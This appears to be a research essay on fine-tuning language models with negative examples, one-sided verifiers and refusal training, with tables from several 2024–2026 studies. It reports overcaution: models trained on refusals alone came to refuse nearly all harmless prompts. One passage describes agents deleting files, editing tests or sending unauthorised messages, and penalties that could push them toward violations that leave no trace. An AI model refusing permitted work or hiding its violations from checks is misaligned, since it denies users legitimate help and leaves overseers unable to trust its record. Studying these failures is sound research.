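The experiments that Cheng cites only partly support the theory. Training with penalties alone matched full training in mathematics, but it later degraded the same models and garbled another model's output. D²O lost nearly all its benefit without the instructions that improved the model's own samples. Cheng reads KTO as evidence that bad labels carry more information than good ones, yet KTO usually worked best when good examples had at least as much total weight as bad ones.

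### Checks that can only say no

Cheng's argument is strongest where a check can prove an answer wrong but not right. For example, a program can pass a test and still have faults the test doesn't cover. Xu, He and colleagues measured this imbalance in answers from Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

| Check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
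|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests of programs (CodeContests) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Rules of a logic puzzle (ZebraLogic) | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model looking for errors in mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Rewarding accepted answers would often reward mistakes, so Xu and colleagues instead penalise the rejected ones with the NPO loss. They use the accepted answers only to weight these penalties, multiplying those for each problem by the share of its samples that passed. If 4 of 16 samples pass, the weight is 0.25, and if none pass it is zero, because the model has produced no better answer for the probability to move to.

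Across five tests, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 46.9 per cent of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9 per cent after training with GRPO and 52.9 per cent after training with this method. On CodeContests, the model trained with this method solved 67.0 per cent of problems within 512 attempts, against 48.5 per cent with GRPO, but only 26.9 per cent on the first attempt, against 37.2 per cent. Penalties helped the model solve more problems when it had many attempts, but a user who reads only one answer would have been better off with GRPO.

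Training on rewards can still work when the checks are imperfect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the checking of programs. The best average test score was 0.892 when 5 per cent of right programs were rejected and 5 per cent of wrong ones accepted, and 0.869 when both rates were 30 per cent. Most of these results come from a single run. Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones, because a model can learn to exploit a fault that a test misses every time.

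### From mathematics to conduct

No program can check the answer to most questions of conduct, so developers usually rely on a reward model, whose scores are only relative. Training often subtracts a batch's average score, as Zhu and colleagues note, so the same response can count as good in one batch and bad in another. If three responses score 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4 and training penalises the response that scored 3. If the other two scores were 0 and 1, training would reward it. Training on "wrong answers alone" therefore has no clear meaning when a reward model does the scoring.

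Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. The judge that Xu and colleagues used in mathematics missed about nine in ten wrong answers. On that test, their method raised Qwen3-8B's score slightly less than GRPO did. Judges may be better at spotting insults than flaws in a proof, but misleading advice can be as hard to detect as those flaws.

The other condition is that the model must already favour good alternatives. When a model is trained away from a wrong answer to a maths problem, its next most likely answer is often right. The same can't be assumed for conduct. Razin and colleagues found that training chat models to prefer one refusal over another made them comply more often.

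A program can check for some kinds of misconduct by searching an AI agent's logs for deleted files, edited tests or messages to people the agent had no permission to contact. A match is good evidence of misconduct, but a clean log doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. Penalising matches without rewarding clean logs avoids rewarding misconduct that went unnoticed, though it can still make violations that leave no trace more likely.

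## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

When a model can only answer or refuse a request, researchers can count both kinds of error, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In experiments on refusal, the choice of harmless prompts greatly affected how often models refused harmless requests, and a dataset of only good responses can include those prompts. The evidence that models also need to see bad responses is much weaker.

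### Counting both errors

XSTest is one of several tests for needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses two others. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts that sound toxic but are supposed to be harmless, including a hard subset that strong models still tend to refuse. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in the same format.

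The label "harmless" is often debatable. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, had a language model check OR-Bench and found that about 20 per cent of its prompts deserved a refusal. Their own test has the same weakness, since safety experts agreed with 91 per cent of its "harmful" labels but only 65 per cent of its "harmless" ones. The ideal refusal rate on prompts labelled harmless is therefore above zero.

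A response that fails to refuse a harmful request isn't always harmful. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) had people examine 44 such responses, and only 25 were harmful. Of the rest, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

### What a second prompt adds

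A simple example shows why the choice of harmless prompts matters. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and its probability of refusing is σ(s). The score s is a sum of up to three parts. One applies to every prompt, one applies if the prompt contains the word "kill", and one applies if the user wants to hurt somebody. All three start at zero, so the model initially refuses half the time.

If p is the current probability of refusing, an SFT step of size 1 on a refusal adds 1 − p to every part that applies to the prompt. A step on a helpful answer subtracts p from every part that applies. The table shows the probability of refusing after ten steps, each using all the demonstrations in the dataset.

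| Demonstrations | "How do I kill a person?" | "How do I kill a Python process?" | "How do I bake bread?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal for the person | 97% | 91% | 76% |
| Refusal for the person, answer for the bread | 91% | 60% | 18% |
| Refusal for the person, answer for the Python process | 83% | 21% | 34% |

Training on the refusal alone raises the model's general tendency to refuse, along with the weight it gives to the word "kill" and to harmful intent, so it starts refusing everything. Adding the answer about bread lowers only the general tendency, so the word "kill" still counts towards refusal as much as the intent does. The Python question differs from the harmful one only in intent, so the model can fit both demonstrations only by relying on intent. This makes the Python question a near miss in Winston's sense, except that the small difference is between prompts instead of responses.

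All three datasets contain only positive examples. Including the matched prompt makes the model slower to learn to refuse the harmful request. The model also refuses the bread question more often than it does when trained with the bread answer, which is a reason to include both kinds of harmless prompt. The example assumes that the model can already recognise intent, but a real model may do so only imperfectly.

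### Training on refusals alone

Zbib and colleagues saw five models that can write Arabic shift towards refusing everything. They fine-tuned each model on refusals alone, then on mixtures of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, and tested the models on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones. The third column shows an early point in refusal-only training, after 5 to 15 updates depending on the model.

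| Model | Before training | Refusals only, early | Refusals only, 30 updates | Selected mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100 | 16.5 / 92.3 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.8 / 100 | 14.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100 / 100 | 22.0 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 23.4 / 90.1 | 82.8 / 100 | 22.6 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 85.4 / 99.8 | 18.6 / 92.4 |

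Thirty updates cover fewer than a thousand examples, so the collapse is very fast. Mixing in helpful answers prevented it in every model. On Llama and the two Qwen models, the selected mixture gave results close to those of refusal-only training at the early point, so the ordinary helpful answers seem mainly to have prevented the collapse. On ALLaM and Fanar, they also reduced both errors below their starting levels.

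The best mixture also differed by model. For each model, Zbib and colleagues chose the run that refused the fewest harmless prompts while still refusing at least 90 per cent of harmful ones. For four models, that run used 95 per cent helpful answers and 5 per cent refusals. With this mixture, Fanar refused only 79.0 per cent of harmful prompts. It needed 20 per cent refusals in the mixture to reach the 90 per cent target, and did so in only two of three runs. The amount of training also varied between mixtures, so the proportions may not fully explain the differences.

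The models' learned refusals depended partly on the form of the language. The harmful training prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic. When Zbib and colleagues wrote test prompts in Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, all five selected models refused fewer than 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and three refused fewer than 55 per cent.

### Harmless prompts that share the harmful wording

Xue and colleagues tested whether harmless examples work better when they resemble the harmful ones. They argue that a model trained to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video also learns to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video". They call these harmless cues "refusal triggers".

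To counter these associations, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3, already altered to refuse almost nothing, on refusals of the original prompts and helpful answers to 248 of the rewritten ones. For comparison, they replaced the rewritten prompts with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

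| Test | Before training | Refusals and generic answers | Refusals and matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

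The matched examples did far better than the generic data with about one-ninetieth as much data, although the model still refused many more harmless requests than before training. The generic data did surprisingly badly, given that Zbib and colleagues prevented a collapse with ordinary helpful answers. In Xue and colleagues' method, a separate weight in the loss sets the balance between refusals and answers, so the generic set may have had less influence than its size suggests.

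A second comparison is better evidence that similarity matters. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the matched prompts again, dropping one detail in one version and several in another. Training on these versions raised refusals on Koala from 21.1 per cent to 54.6 and 60.3 per cent respectively. The share of harmful requests not refused fell from 8.0 per cent to 3.5 and 4.2 per cent. Closer matches reduced false refusals but let slightly more harmful requests through, as in the simple model.

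The choice of prompts mattered in reinforcement learning too. The model refused 67 per cent of JailbreakBench's harmless requests when trained on generic prompts, compared with 18 per cent when trained on matched ones. All these figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they miss refusals worded differently.

### A boundary inside one topic

Sometimes a developer wants a model to refuse only some requests on a topic. For example, a civics tutor should explain an election but might have to refuse to write propaganda about it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction.

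The first training set contained only refusals of harmful political requests. The model's refusal rate on manipulative political requests rose from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But the training also made it refuse harmless questions unrelated to politics, and its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2 to 74 per cent.

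The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one manipulative and one harmless. They added about 5,000 harmless prompts from such pairs to a training set of refusals and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals fell from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. Since the researchers added prompts without replacing any, some of the improvement could have come from having more harmless data of any kind.

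On the harmless prompts, the method minimised KL(p₀ ‖ p), where p₀ is the original model's distribution and p is that of the model in training. This is the reverse of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, so it averages over the original model's responses. In practice, the method compares the two models' probabilities token by token along a given answer. Ideally, the result is the same as SFT on unlimited samples from the original model, so the method avoids favouring one good answer over others. In the blue sky example, it would preserve B, which SFT on A suppresses, but it would also preserve C. No response in the data carries a negative label.

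Who wrote the answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced helpful answers from an outside dataset with the model's own answers to nearly the same prompts, after checking that none were refusals. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent. Li and colleagues, who built the Index chat model, found a similar effect with preference pairs. Human-written refusals, to which their model assigned very low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The team avoided both problems by using refusals that the model wrote itself under a temporary instruction.

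Relying on the model's own refusals can leave gaps in the data. On its first attempt, Qwen3-8B failed to produce a usable refusal for about 20 per cent of the harmful prompts. Discarding these prompts would probably have removed many of the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 0.2 per cent.

### Adding preference pairs

If a model can only answer or refuse, a preference pair teaches it little more than a demonstration does. SFT on an answer raises the logit of answering and lowers the logit of refusing by the same amount. DPO on "answering preferred to refusing" also moves the two logits equally in those directions, but with a different step size. A pair can add information only about which answer or which refusal is better.

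Zbib and colleagues' experiments with DPO are consistent with this. After SFT, they trained on 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 pairs with harmless prompts. In one version, the harmless pairs contained two helpful answers. In the other, each harmless pair ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal, which directly marks the refusal as bad. The cells again show the shares of harmless and harmful prompts refused.

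| Model | After SFT | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

Adding pairs that marked needless refusals as bad changed the false refusal rate by no more than one percentage point on three models, and Llama refused more harmless prompts with those pairs than without them. In general, DPO made the Qwen models less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless prompts, and made Llama more likely to refuse both. These results come from single runs, and DPO can be erratic. In another run on pairs of helpful answers, Llama refused 74.8 per cent of harmless prompts.

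In an earlier experiment, DPO also reduced one type of error but increased the other. In *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), SFT with written-out reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's score for avoiding unsafe responses from 76.7 to 90.5 per cent and cut false refusals from 21.0 to 9.5 per cent. DPO then raised the safety score to 95.2 per cent but increased false refusals to 13.4 per cent, even though the researchers had tried to balance the data. Reinforcement learning after the same SFT slightly improved both measures.

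Neuwinger and colleagues got much better results from DPO. They replaced the harmful words in a prompt with a blank, translated the rest, and filled the blank with either harmful or harmless words. This gave them matched prompts in 60 languages, and they trained on 44 of them. The SFT data combined refusals and helpful answers to such prompts with much more general instruction data. The table gives the share of harmless matched prompts each model refused, then the share of harmful ones it answered unsafely, averaged across languages.

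| Model | Released chat model | After further SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 / 10.3 | 13.4 / 3.0 | 6.3 / 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 / 15.9 | 14.1 / 1.7 | 5.3 / 2.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7 / 21.5 | 28.4 / 4.3 | 19.8 / 2.9 |

SFT greatly reduced unsafe answers but increased false refusals, despite the matched prompts. DPO then reversed part or most of that increase, and unsafe answers stayed rare. On Apertus, the full procedure reduced both unsafe answers and false refusals.

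The pairs came from the models' own samples. For Apertus, 53,184 pairs ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, and only 5,088 ranked a refusal above an unsafe answer, because the fine-tuned model seldom complied with harmful requests. About 91 per cent of the pairs thus encouraged it to answer. The loss also included an SFT term on the chosen responses, so the improvement could have come from the rejected refusals, the additional helpful answers, or both.

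OR-Bench would lead to different conclusions about some of the same models. Further SFT reduced Apertus's refusals from 82.6 to 27.4 per cent, and DPO then raised them to 34.6 per cent. Olmo's rate fell from 52.5 to 26.4 per cent, then rose to 49.8 per cent. For both models, each stage moved false refusals on OR-Bench in the opposite direction from those on the matched prompts. Besides the doubtful labels, the language of the test may matter. On the English matched prompts alone, Olmo's false refusals stayed at about 10 per cent.

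DPO can also fail to teach refusal at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it on a small Portuguese-language model before the model had any safety SFT. In one attempt, the training measures were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. DPO had taught it to rank one given text above another, but refusing depends on the first tokens the model generates. Razin and colleagues showed that training on preference pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model comply more often.

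### When DPO brings back the untrained model

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, a study of Hausa, reports that DPO cut false refusals from 40.5 to 11.0 per cent. It concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. But the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a false refusal rate of 9.6 per cent before the study's training, so the rate after DPO was still slightly higher than at the start.

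The smaller training set had 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected. The larger set added 7,000 uncorrected translations. A language model gave each response to 500 harmful prompts a quality score from 0 to 1 and judged whether the trained model answered 200 harmless prompts.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality of responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
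| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

On all three measures, the DPO models scored almost the same as the untrained model. The sample responses show the same pattern. When a user asked in Hausa what "dahu" is, the untrained model and both DPO models answered in Chinese, while both SFT models answered in Hausa. When asked how to steal candles, the untrained model and the DPO models wrote muddled text about the shop and never refused. DPO seems to have undone the effects of SFT, or to have started from the wrong version of the model, rather than making its refusals more accurate.

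All five versions scored 100 per cent for safety on harmful prompts, because muddled text counted as safe. The safety score therefore can't show whether DPO helped.

The study also attributes the small effect of the extra 7,000 pairs to their content. Each pair contained two safe responses of different quality, so the pairs gave no information about when to refuse. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a poor test of it if DPO was erasing the effects of SFT anyway.

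### Safety at each stage of an open recipe

Commercial developers rarely release intermediate versions of their models, but some open projects do. Several of these follow the recipe set by Tülu 3, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes as having three stages: SFT, DPO with some on-policy data, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. When the OLMo 2 team compared learning rates for DPO, the average score they plotted left out safety.

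*Olmo 3* uses the same three stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7B versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to two sets of harmful prompts. "Instruct" is the ordinary chat model, and "Think" reasons at length before it answers.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
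| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced most of the improvement in safety. DPO made both models less safe, and reinforcement learning restored some of the lost safety on SORRY-Bench. The safest version overall was the chat model after SFT, which uses only demonstrations.

However, that version also refused more harmless requests on most tests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured false refusals of 10.4 per cent on XSTest after SFT and 3.2 per cent in the final chat model. On JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 19.2 to 9.0 per cent. On OR-Bench, it rose from 10.1 to 52.5 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If XSTest and JailbreakBench are the better measures, the later stages reduced needless refusals but also made the model somewhat less safe.

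Both stages included some safety data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 demonstrations and 2,203 preference pairs from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should not simply fulfil. But most of the preference pairs concerned other things, and Blank and colleagues found that the chat model also learned unintended sycophancy from its pairs. Similar side effects could have weakened refusals, but comparing the stages can't show whether they did.

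### Prompts or responses

The evidence is clearest for contrast between prompts. When Xue and colleagues kept the harmful examples the same and rewrote the harmless ones to be progressively less similar to them, false refusals rose sharply. López-Ávila and colleagues found a large improvement on new pairs of prompts, though they also added data. Neither group marked any response as bad in training.

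The benefit of contrast between responses is harder to isolate. Zbib and colleagues came closest by changing only the content of the harmless pairs, but the change made little difference. Neuwinger and colleagues achieved much more with DPO, but they used matched prompts, added many helpful answers and used refusals as the rejected responses, all at the same time. Further SFT on only the chosen answers from the same pairs would show how much the rejected ones contributed.

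Counting refusals may also miss the cases where bad responses are most useful for training. Neuwinger and colleagues include prompts that call for a helpful answer without certain dangerous details, so refusing and answering in full are both wrong. A preference pair could contrast a good answer with the same answer plus one dangerous sentence, showing exactly which sentence to leave out. But they excluded these prompts from their measure of false refusals, and a test that only checks whether the model refused would count the dangerous answer as a success.
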